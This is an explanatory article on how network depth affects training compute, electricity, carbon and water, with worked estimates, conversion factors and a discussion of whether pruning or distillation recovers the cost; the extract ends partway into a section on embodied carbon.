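# The energy and carbon cost of training deeper neural networks, and what pruning can recover

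## Background on depth, training, inference and pruning

A deep neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the result of the layer before. The number of layers is the network's depth (L). Adding layers often makes a network more accurate, but it also adds arithmetic, which increases the electricity used in training and the greenhouse gases emitted in generating it. The accuracy gains tend to shrink as depth grows. *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model* (2026) reports that, in one family of speaker-recognition networks, training with 419 layers took more than four times as much energy as training with 200, for a negligible difference in accuracy on recordings unlike the training data.

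Engineers can often remove some of a network's layers after training, so that it uses less electricity each time someone runs it. Whether these savings offset the electricity already used depends on how much training and removing the layers consumed, and on how much the smaller network is used. Developers rarely publish these figures together.

### Layers, parameters and tokens

The examples here are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the network's width (N). Every layer takes in such a list and passes on another of the same length. Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, writes the arithmetic of a simple layer in two lines, which in plain notation are:

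> z = W × x + b
>
> output = f(z)

Here x is the incoming list, W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a short list of additional numbers, and f is a fixed non-linear function. Without f, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. The numbers in W and b are parameters (P), which are adjusted during training. A square weight table with a width of 4,096 holds about 16.8 million parameters. A layer in a modern language model has several weight tables, some larger than that. Some of the tables belong to attention heads, which use information from earlier tokens to process the current one, and the rest process each token separately.

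Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8.0 billion parameters. The sizes of the shortened versions listed in *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) imply that each layer holds about 0.22 billion parameters. Roughly another billion sit outside the layers, in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Cutting the depth to 16 layers therefore leaves 4.5 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues label this a 50% pruning ratio, although the parameter count falls by only 44%, so a claim about "half the model" could refer to either layers or parameters.

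### What a training step does

Training usually starts from random parameters and improves them over many steps. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers from first to last, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A loss function measures the difference between those predictions and the actual text as a single number.

The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. For every parameter it computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The calculation at each layer uses the result from the layer after it and values from the forward pass, so the computer has to hold those forward-pass values in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Spyra notes that this memory requirement grows linearly with depth.

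Then comes the update, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

> new W = old W − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Common optimisers scale it separately for each parameter. After the update, training continues with the next batch.

Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. It needs only the forward pass, because there are no gradients to compute or weights to update. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and computes each token using all L layers. Each layer therefore uses energy during training and again for every token while the model is in service.

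### Pruning, distillation and the cost already spent

Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that matter least to its output. Depth pruning removes whole layers, width pruning removes a layer's attention heads or channels (single positions in the layer's lists of numbers), and sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero while keeping the network's shape.

As *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) explains, removing a whole layer is mechanically simple because its inputs and outputs match in size. The layers on either side therefore still fit together. The shortened network usually performs worse at first, but training it further, called retraining, restores some of the lost performance.

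Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns either from text the teacher generated or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods require running the teacher over the training material, which also uses energy.

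Pruning reduces the energy needed to run a deep network but not the energy used to train it, because "a large parent must be pretrained before it can be pruned" (Xu and colleagues). Pretraining is the long main training run on general text. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues pretrained a 32-layer network of the Llama design on 200 billion tokens, removed 16 of the layers, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. The 16 discarded layers had taken part in the whole 200-billion-token run and, since the layers are all the same size, had used about as much energy as the 16 that stayed.

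Pruning can still save training energy. Someone who needs a small model may be able to download a large pretrained model and prune it instead of training one from scratch. The saving comes from avoiding that training run, and its size depends on how good a small model trained directly would have been.

Reuse also raises the question of how much of the large teacher model's training footprint to assign to each student. Attieh and colleagues assign a fraction between 0 and 1, using 1 if the teacher was trained only to produce that student and 1/K if it produced K students. If the footprint is unknown, they treat it as already spent and assign none of it to the student. This choice can determine whether distillation looks worthwhile, but it doesn't change how much carbon the teacher's training emitted.

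### The accounting identity

One sum covers every route to a working model, whether deep or shallow, pruned or left whole:

> total energy = development + final training run + compression + (number of uses × energy per use)

The pruning experiment by Xu and colleagues shows what goes where.

| Term | What it covers | In the 32-layer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Experiments, failed runs and tuning | Short trial runs at five learning rates |
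| Final training run | The run that produces the released model | 200 billion tokens through 32 layers |
| Compression | Pruning, retraining or distillation | Choosing which layers to cut, then 50 billion tokens through 16 layers |
| Uses × energy per use | Inference | Every later token through 16 layers instead of 32 |

Some energy use is easy to misclassify. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, counts as part of the final training run when it shapes the released model and as development when it is a trial. A teacher's forward passes during distillation count as compression, even though the arithmetic is the same as in inference. Leaving them out makes distillation appear to use much less energy than it does. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) found that distilling a one-billion-parameter student with a teacher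 took about 2.4 times the energy of fine-tuning the student directly.

Earlier versions of the sum had fewer terms. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) added training energy to the number of queries times the energy per query. In their worked example, training takes 10% of a model's energy and serving takes 90%. A change that doubles the training energy but cuts serving energy by a fifth lowers the total from 100 to 20 + 72 = 92. If the split is even, the same change raises the total from 100 to 100 + 40 = 140. The two cases differ only in how much people use the network. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) hold that inference has become the larger burden for high-traffic products, while the earlier terms in the sum dominate for research models that few people run.

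Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, give the published formula closest to the full identity. They add consumption from experimentation to that from training and divide by the number of lifetime uses, so the figure for each use includes its share of everything that came before. They criticize single-stage figures for not showing that a saving at one stage can raise consumption at another.

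A comparison of two models' energy use must measure both over the same unit, such as a token, a query or a batch of queries, and at comparable quality. A pruned model that gets more answers wrong is not providing the same service, even if it uses much less electricity.

Whether pruning saves energy also depends on what the pruned model is compared with. A pruned model and its unpruned parent share the same development and final training run, so the energy used in those stages cancels when the two are compared. Pruning then saves energy overall once the savings in inference exceed the energy used for compression. The break-even point is the amount of use at which the two are equal. When the comparison is with a small model trained from scratch, the development and training energy does not cancel, and the pruned model may have used far more energy before inference begins.

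Converting the total to emissions means multiplying each quantity of electricity by the carbon intensity of its supply, then adding embodied carbon, the emissions from making the hardware and buildings. Fernandez and colleagues assign hardware emissions by time, so a job that occupies a chip for 1% of its working life is assigned 1% of the emissions from making it. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) used a four-year chip life in their accounts for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Embodied carbon came to 172 of about 4,251 tonnes, or 4%. They call that estimate rough because chip makers do not disclose manufacturing impacts, though Fernandez and colleagues point to recent disclosures by NVIDIA that may improve such estimates.

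### How the debate began in 2019

Two papers from mid-2019 started most of this discussion. In one of them, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) ran popular language models for up to a day each, measured the power draw and scaled it up to the published training times. They estimated that training BERT, a Google model then in wide use, took about 1,507 kWh. They also went through the logs of an earlier project of their own and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, which together took about 2,000 times the computing hours of training one model.

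Their most famous number was an estimate that a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many candidate designs, emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2 equivalent (284 tonnes), about the lifetime emissions of five cars. It was much too high. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, explained that the search had used small stand-in tasks, while the estimate assumed full-size ones. They calculated that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google's own data centres.

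The popular press made things worse by reporting the search figure as the emissions from training one model. The same 2019 table gave 192 pounds for training the large version of the Transformer, the design in question, once. Spyra (2025) still gives the five-car comparison as the footprint of training a single large language model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces how best-effort estimates like this one became misinformation once they lost their context. It is useful to check which term of the identity any such figure belongs to.

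*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper, gave the name "Red AI" to research that improves accuracy by using more computing power, and proposed that papers report efficiency alongside accuracy. Its rule of thumb was that the computation needed to produce a result grows in proportion to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of tuning experiments. Adding layers raises E, and D and H multiply the increase. Schwartz and colleagues compared versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network, with different numbers of layers and found that large increases in computation brought no comparable increase in accuracy. They also observed that most work on efficient inference reduces only E and ignores D and H, a criticism that also applies to pruning.

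The 2019 figures are out of date. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model alone took about 1,423 MWh, over 900 times the estimate for BERT. Morrison and colleagues attribute 82.2% of the project's GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to development.

### The order of decisions

A developer planning a model first estimates how much energy use and carbon emissions each extra layer would add to training, then chooses the depth based on that estimate and the expected amount of use. This is the last point at which the developer can avoid a layer's training footprint entirely. During training, the footprint also depends on the hardware, the location and the number of trial runs. Once training ends, its footprint is fixed, and the developer decides whether to compress the network and by which method. Finally, the developer compares the total footprint with those of the alternatives, including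 a smaller network that would never have needed pruning.

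## Estimating the training compute that extra layers add

Before starting a training run, a developer can estimate its training compute from the network's depth, its width and the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute (C) is the total number of FLOPs in the run, where a FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. To estimate C, the developer multiplies the number of parameters by the FLOPs each parameter needs per token and by the number of tokens.

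### Counting the parameters

Llama, Olmo and most other current language models are transformers, which stack L layers of the same design. In the standard form, the attention part of each layer has four N × N weight matrices, where N is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Three of them turn that list into the lists that the attention heads compare and combine, and the fourth merges the results. The feed-forward part of the layer has two matrices, one that expands each token's list from N numbers to 4N and one that shrinks it back.

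> attention: 4 × N²
>
> feed-forward: 2 × (N × 4N) = 8 × N²
>
> P ≈ 12 × N² × L

This count comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which leaves out a few small terms and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. In that paper, N is the number of parameters, not the width. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose weight matrices have slightly different proportions, the formula gives 0.20 billion parameters per layer, while the actual figure is 0.22 billion.

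The examples from here on use two networks of width 2,048, one with 24 layers and one with 48. Each layer has 12 × 2,048² = 50.3 million parameters, so the networks have 1.21 billion and 2.42 billion.

Doubling the depth doubles the parameters, while doubling the width quadruples them. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks that learn to control simulated robots, states the reverse, that the parameter count "scales linearly with width but quadratically with depth". Its own figures contradict this, with about 35 million parameters for 4 layers of width 2,048 and about 2 million for 32 layers of width 256. If parameters grew as N × L², for width N and depth L, the 32-layer network would be eight times larger than the 4-layer one. The study's layers are simpler than a transformer's, with roughly N² weights each, so N² × L gives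 16.8 million and 2.1 million. The published 35 million is about double the first estimate, presumably because it includes tables that the estimate omits. The paper's practical point, that adding depth can enlarge a network with fewer extra parameters than adding width, still holds because it depends on the correct relation.

### From parameters to FLOPs

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show why: each table multiplication in the forward pass becomes two of the same size in the backward pass. One computes the gradient for the weights, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs. Together the two passes take 2 + 4 = 6 FLOPs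 per parameter per token:

> C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here D is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, so a second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, because those comparisons use no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimate this work at 2 × L × N × n FLOPs per token in the forward pass, where n is the context length, the number of tokens the model handles together. This adds a fraction n/(12N) to the 2P FLOPs already counted. At a width of 2,048, a context of 2,048 tokens adds 8%, one of 8,192 adds a third, and at 24,576 the comparisons take as much compute as everything else in the layers. This work also grows in proportion to L, so it adds compute to every layer but doesn't change the effect of doubling the depth.

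The compute for the token tables outside the layers doesn't depend on depth. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no arithmetic, but the output table produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, the output table adds 8.5% to the compute of the 24-layer network and 4.3% to that of the 48-layer one. Doubling the layers therefore multiplies the combined compute of the layers and output table by 1.92 instead of 2.

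In small models, embedding tables can hold most of the parameters. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, list one model at 60 million parameters, but it has only 27.3 million outside these tables. Checking a compute claim therefore requires knowing which count it uses. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that two of the most cited papers on the subject count differently, with one excluding the tables and the other including them.

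Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction. Their layers contain several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only some of them. P in the compute formula must therefore count only the active parameters, which are those a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ listed in *training tokens per parameter*, a table from the research group Epoch AI. The total count gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. *Carbon Scaling* (Jiang and Chen, 2025) makes the same correction by dividing 6PD by the number of experts, assuming that each token uses one.

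For looped models, 6PD underestimates training compute if P counts only the stored parameters. These models run the same layers several times for each token, which adds depth and compute without adding parameters. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), for instance, compares looped models of about 135 million parameters with an ordinary transformer of 238 million. For a looped model, L has to count every application of a layer.

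### What doubling the depth does to compute

Combining the two formulas gives C ≈ 72 × N² × L × D. If width and tokens stay fixed, compute grows in proportion to depth. Training the running example on 100 billion tokens takes 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per layer, or about 7.2 × 10²⁰ for the 24-layer network and 1.45 × 10²¹ for the 48-layer network.

A larger network can also make good use of more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens. They concluded that tokens should double whenever parameters double. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

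The reason for a constant ratio lies in the equation that they fitted to the loss:

> loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. With compute fixed, P × D is fixed too, so more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would reduce it by the same amount. Because the fitted α and β are nearly equal, this happens when D/P is approximately (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the size of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this and notes that B ≈ 2.85 × A with α ≈ 0.35 reproduces the ratio of 20.

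Setting D = 20P turns the compute formula into C ≈ 120 × P². Doubling the depth now doubles both the parameters and the tokens, so it quadruples the compute. The 24-layer network needs 1.75 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train on 24 billion tokens, and the 48-layer network needs 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train on 48 billion.

The factor of four depends on the rule for choosing how many tokens to train on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73, while data grows much more slowly. Under their rule, doubling the parameters multiplies compute by only about 2.6. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size.

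Current models use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Among 257 models whose reports state both parameter and token counts, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 for dense models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, 210 for dense models of 10 to 100 billion, and 1,640 per active parameter for mixture-of-experts models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 6 trillion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in downloadable models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. The choice of parameter count matters here too. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per total parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, but 400 per active parameter.

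| Training tokens | 24 layers (FLOPs) | 48 layers (FLOPs) | Effect of doubling depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion for both | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.45 × 10²¹ | × 2 |
| 20 per parameter | 1.75 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | × 4 |
| 1,040 per parameter | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²² | × 4 |

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, excluding inference. Developers exceed it because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a larger one of the same quality. In the running example, moving from 20 to 1,040 tokens per parameter multiplies training compute by 52, much more than doubling the depth does under either assumption.

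In practice, the proportional rule may describe developers' choices better than the quadrupling rule. According to Epoch AI's table, the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. When a developer trains every model in a family on the same text, a model with twice the parameters takes twice the compute. A claim that extra layers require "quadratically more" compute therefore needs evidence that the deeper model was trained on more tokens.

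### Deeper at the same size

Adding layers at a fixed width makes a network both deeper and larger. Doubling the depth without changing the number of parameters requires dividing the width by √2. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,448 has 1.21 billion parameters, the same as the 24-layer network in the running example, and needs the same 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train on 100 billion tokens. The changes in the terms the formula omits roughly cancel. With a 2,048-token context, comparing tokens adds 12% in the narrower network instead of 8%, while the output table adds 6% instead of 8.5%.

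In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs like this, including one network with 32 layers of width 1,984 and another with 179 layers of width 832. The formula gives them 1.51 and 1.49 billion parameters in their layers, so each training token takes nearly the same compute in both, although the second is more than five times deeper. The formula doesn't measure which network learns more from that compute, which also matters when choosing a depth.

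Most of the extra compute in the 48-layer example therefore comes from its larger number of parameters. Doubling the 24-layer network's width to 4,096 would have taken more compute than doubling its depth. The wider network would have had 4.83 billion parameters and required 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train on the same 100 billion tokens.

### Why depth costs more on real hardware

Networks trained with the same number of FLOPs can differ in training time and electricity use. Chips can split the arithmetic within a layer and run it in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before. Narrow layers therefore provide less arithmetic to split, so each chip performs smaller matrix multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an NVIDIA H100 chip working with 8-bit numbers needs square matrices of about 896 by 896 to avoid leaving its arithmetic units idle while it fetches data.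 Processing more tokens together can partly compensate for smaller matrices.

For very large runs, they suggest wider and shallower models as one way to keep chips busy. In their baseline model of a three-month run, moving data begins to reduce chip use significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOPs. The running example is about ten million times smaller, and its depth mostly causes delay within each step. Dey and colleagues also note that delays worsen with depth, but they add that deep, narrow networks can suit hardware with little memory, which can load them one layer at a time.

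#### Storing or recomputing activations

Memory is a more common problem, since a deeper network has more activations, the forward-pass values that the computer keeps for the backward pass. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, work out the storage for a standard transformer layer with 16-bit numbers:

> bytes per layer = s × b × N × (34 + 5 × a × s / N)

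Here s is the length of each text sequence in tokens, b is the number of sequences processed together, and a is the number of attention heads. Suppose the networks in the running example have 16 heads and process one sequence of 2,048 tokens. Each layer then stores 0.48 gigabytes, or 11.5 gigabytes for 24 layers and 23 for 48. Processing b sequences together multiplies these figures by b, and the parameters and the optimiser's records also need memory.

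When the activations do not fit in memory, the software can discard some of them and compute them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation keeps only the input to each layer and requires a second forward pass, so training takes 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, an increase of 33%. Selective recomputation discards only the large tables of comparisons between tokens, which use a lot of memory but take little arithmetic to rebuild.

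| What stays in memory | 24 layers | 48 layers | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 11.5 GB | 23.0 GB | None |
| All except the token comparisons | 3.4 GB | 6.8 GB | 2–7% more time |
| Only each layer's input | 0.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 33% more FLOPs |

Korthikanti and colleagues measured the times in the middle row on models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters. On the same models, full recomputation added 36% to 39% to the time per layer, a little more than expected from the arithmetic alone. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical systems, still uses full recomputation by default, but reduces the overhead by also keeping the results that save the most arithmetic per byte.

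Doubling a network's depth can therefore more than double its training compute when memory is limited. If the 24-layer network fits on the available chips and the 48-layer network needs full recomputation, the compute on 100 billion tokens rises from 7.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a factor of 2.7. Selective recomputation would avoid most of the compute that full recomputation adds. Korthikanti and colleagues call the arithmetic that the model requires "model FLOPs" and all the arithmetic that the chips perform "hardware FLOPs". The 6PD formula estimates only model FLOPs, and the hardware figure for the same training run can be a third higher.

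#### Idle time in pipelines

A network too large for one group of chips has to be divided further. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next. If the whole batch of text moved through together, only one stage would be working at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, which follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits p − 1 turns for its first piece and then works for m turns. The backward pass repeats the pattern in reverse, so the idle share of the time is:

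> idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

The running example is too small to need a pipeline, and Korthikanti and colleagues ran even their 22-billion-parameter model without one. For their 530-billion-parameter model, they spread 105 layers over 35 stages and used 280 microbatches, which gives an idle share of 11% by the formula. Doubling the depth with the same number of layers per stage and the same number of microbatches would require 70 stages and raise the idle share to 20%. *PipeFill* (2024) explains that engineers cannot always avoid the extra stages, because once they have divided each layer among as many chips as they can, they can fit a larger model only by adding stages.

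Better scheduling recovers much of the loss. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes giving each group of chips several separate blocks of layers instead of one long block. With v blocks per group, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the groups must communicate more. Korthikanti and colleagues used three blocks per group, which brings the 11% down to about 4%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a later schedule that removes the idle time altogether. Earlier stages wait only for the gradients of their outputs, so each stage can put off computing its weight gradients until it would otherwise be idle. That schedule needs about twice the memory, which deep networks already tend to run short of.

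An idle chip adds nothing to the FLOP count but still uses electricity. Jiang and Chen divide a chip's power into a dynamic part, which rises with its workload, and a static part, which it draws even when idle.

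## Converting compute into electricity, carbon and water

Because idle chips draw power too, an energy estimate depends on how long a run occupies its chips as well as on its FLOPs. The full conversion takes four steps:

> chip-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)
>
> electricity in kWh = chip-hours × chip power in kW × server overhead × PUE
>
> emissions in kg = electricity × carbon intensity
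>
> water in litres = electricity × water per kWh

Utilisation is the average share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Server overhead accounts for the electricity used by the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the chips. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use, so it accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion.

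The running example uses NVIDIA H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the 48-layer network's 1.45 × 10²¹ FLOPs take about 1,020 chip-hours, or a little over five days on a server with eight chips. At 0.6 kW per chip, the chips use 611 kWh. Multiplying this by a server overhead of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 gives 1,275 kWh. The server overhead, the PUE, the carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh and the water use of 1.29 litres per kWh all come from the Olmo 3 accounts by Morrison and colleagues.

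| Training on 100 billion tokens | 24 layers | 48 layers | Each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 510 | 1,020 | 21 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 640 | 1,275 | 27 |
| Emissions (kg CO2e) | 210 | 420 | 9 |
| Water (litres) | 820 | 1,645 | 34 |

Anyone who knows the chip-hours can skip the first step. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), most published estimates are reverse-engineered in this way because developers rarely disclose the power their chips drew. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies the method to 5,227 downloadable models, estimating power draw as the chip's rated power multiplied by an assumed runtime factor.

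### How far each factor can be wrong

Utilisation is the least certain factor in the energy estimate, but it can be calculated for Olmo 3 because Morrison and colleagues published its training hours. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens took 1,050,287 H100-hours. The 6PD formula gives 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is 31% of what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time. An estimate assuming 40% utilisation and 0.6 kW per chip would have been 1,013 MWh, while the developers reported 1,423 MWh. With Olmo 3's utilisation and its chip power of about 0.65 kW, the 48-layer run would need about 1,790 kWh instead of 1,275 kWh.

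The error can be much larger. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours for a French model with 7 billion parameters and a training corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens. Those figures imply a utilisation of only about 5%, unless the hours include work other than pretraining. An estimate that assumed 40% utilisation would have given less than an eighth of the reported hours.

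The 6PD formula counts model FLOPs, so the utilisation must be the share of peak speed that goes to model FLOPs. Recomputing activations already lowers this utilisation, so raising the FLOP count to 8PD as well would count the recomputation twice. Studies of data centres also use "utilisation" in a different sense. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume 80% for training servers, but they count a server that is actively training as close to 100%, whatever share of its peak speed it reaches. Using their 80% in the formula above would halve the estimate.

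Chip power is easier to estimate. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and Morrison and colleagues measured 620 to 649 watts during pretraining. Epoch AI assumes three-quarters of the maximum, or 525 watts. Power also changes little when utilisation falls. Jiang and Chen cite an experiment in which utilisation dropped by 37% and power by only 6%. A poorly used chip therefore takes longer to finish while still drawing nearly full power.

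The server overhead of 1.74 is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying 1.53, for the other parts of the server, by 1.14, for network switches and similar equipment. Both numbers come from NVIDIA's specifications for peak operation of the GB200, a newer system than the H100. For a cluster of H100s, Epoch AI used 2.03. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the Olmo models, left this factor out and described its energy figures as a lower bound.

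The H100 section of Jean Zay, the supercomputer that trained Lucie, uses about 0.75 kWh of metered electricity per chip-hour for computing and storage, compared with 0.6 × 1.74 = 1.04 kWh in the running example. Its servers may use less electricity beyond the chips, its chips may run below 0.6 kW, or both.

| Factor | Value used | Basis | Other published values | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
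| Utilisation | 40% | Assumed | 31% (Olmo 3) | +29% |
| Chip power | 0.6 kW | Rounded from measurements | 0.525 to 0.7 kW | −13% to +17% |
| Server overhead | 1.74 | Specifications of a newer system | 1 (left out) to 2.03 | −43% to +17% |
| PUE | 1.2 | Reported by the data centre | 1.1 to 1.4 | −8% to +17% |
| Carbon intensity | 0.332 kg/kWh | Reported by the electricity supplier | 0.022 (France) to 0.49 (gas) | −93% to +48% |
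| Water | 1.29 L/kWh | Estimated from the power supply | 0.93 to 3.10 L/kWh | −28% to +140% |

The factors are multiplied together, so their errors compound. The estimate for the 48-layer run is about 590 kWh with the lowest value of each energy factor in the table and about 2,600 kWh with the highest.

Comparing the energy use of two depths is much more reliable than estimating either total. Both networks use the same chips in the same building, so the conversion factors cancel and doubling the layers doubles the energy. Utilisation may not cancel, because it can fall as a network gets deeper. If the 48-layer network ran at 35% utilisation while the 24-layer one stayed at 40%, it would use about 1,460 kWh, 2.3 times as much as the shallower network.

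### The same run on different grids

Moving a training run to a different electricity grid can change its emissions far more than halving the network's depth does. Léobet and colleagues report emissions of 21.7 grams per kWh for French electricity in 2024 and 19.6 for 2025, while Epoch AI uses 490 grams for power from natural gas. The figure below for a coal-heavy grid is a round number for illustration.

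| Electricity supply | kg CO2e per kWh | 24 layers (kg) | 48 layers (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 0.022 | 14 | 28 |
| Austin, Texas | 0.332 | 210 | 420 |
| Natural gas | 0.49 | 310 | 625 |
| Coal-heavy grid | 0.80 | 510 | 1,020 |

Training the 48-layer network in France emits about an eighteenth as much carbon as training the 24-layer network on the coal-heavy grid, though it uses twice the electricity. Low emissions therefore don't show that a network took little electricity to train, and claims about efficiency also need a figure in kilowatt-hours.

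The grid average may also be the wrong number to use. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, explains that AI companies short of grid connections have turned to generating power on site, usually from gas. For a data centre running on its own turbines, the relevant carbon intensity is that of the turbines, not the local grid.

#### Location-based and market-based accounting

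Companies report emissions from electricity in two ways under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions accounts. Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including through certificates for renewable generation elsewhere.

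If the developer of the 48-layer network buys renewable certificates for all 1,275 kWh, the market-based emissions figure falls to zero, while the location-based figure stays at about 420 kg. Both can be correct under the standard, but the market-based figure doesn't help in choosing a depth, because it would also be zero for a 480-layer network if certificates covered all its electricity.

Research papers don't always keep to this distinction. The figure of 0.332 is the average that Austin Energy reports for the electricity it supplies, and the Protocol treats a supplier's rate as a market-based input. For a second cluster, in Iowa, the 2025 Olmo study used the state average, which is location-based. The study also found that Meta's reports on its Llama models changed method between versions. The first used the US average carbon intensity, the second did not specify one, and the third used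 a regional one, so part of any difference between the models' published emissions comes from the accounting. All three reports assumed that the chips drew full power throughout.

#### Water

Data centres consume water on site when they cool equipment by evaporation, and off site through the power stations that supply them. The cluster that trained Olmo 3 has closed-loop cooling, so Morrison and colleagues count no water on site and 1.29 litres per kWh at the power stations. For the Iowa cluster, Morrison and colleagues assume 3.10 litres per kWh in their 2025 study. At that rate, the 48-layer run would consume about 3,950 litres instead of 1,645.

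In France, each kilowatt-hour uses 0.07 litres of water on site and 0.86 litres off site, so a figure that covers only on-site cooling misses most of the water. Léobet and colleagues attribute about 76 cubic metres of on-site water to Lucie, which is probably about double what it should be. They assign Lucie 5% of the whole supercomputer's water, but 5% is Lucie's share of the H100 section alone, which uses a little under half of the electricity. Multiplying Lucie's electricity, about 519 MWh, by the French rates gives 36 cubic metres on site and about 450 at the power stations.

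### Embodied carbon

Analysts calculate a run's share of embodied carbon by spreading the manufacturing emissions over the hours the hardware will work:

> embodied carbon per chip-hour = manufacturing emissions ÷ (years of life × hours used per year)

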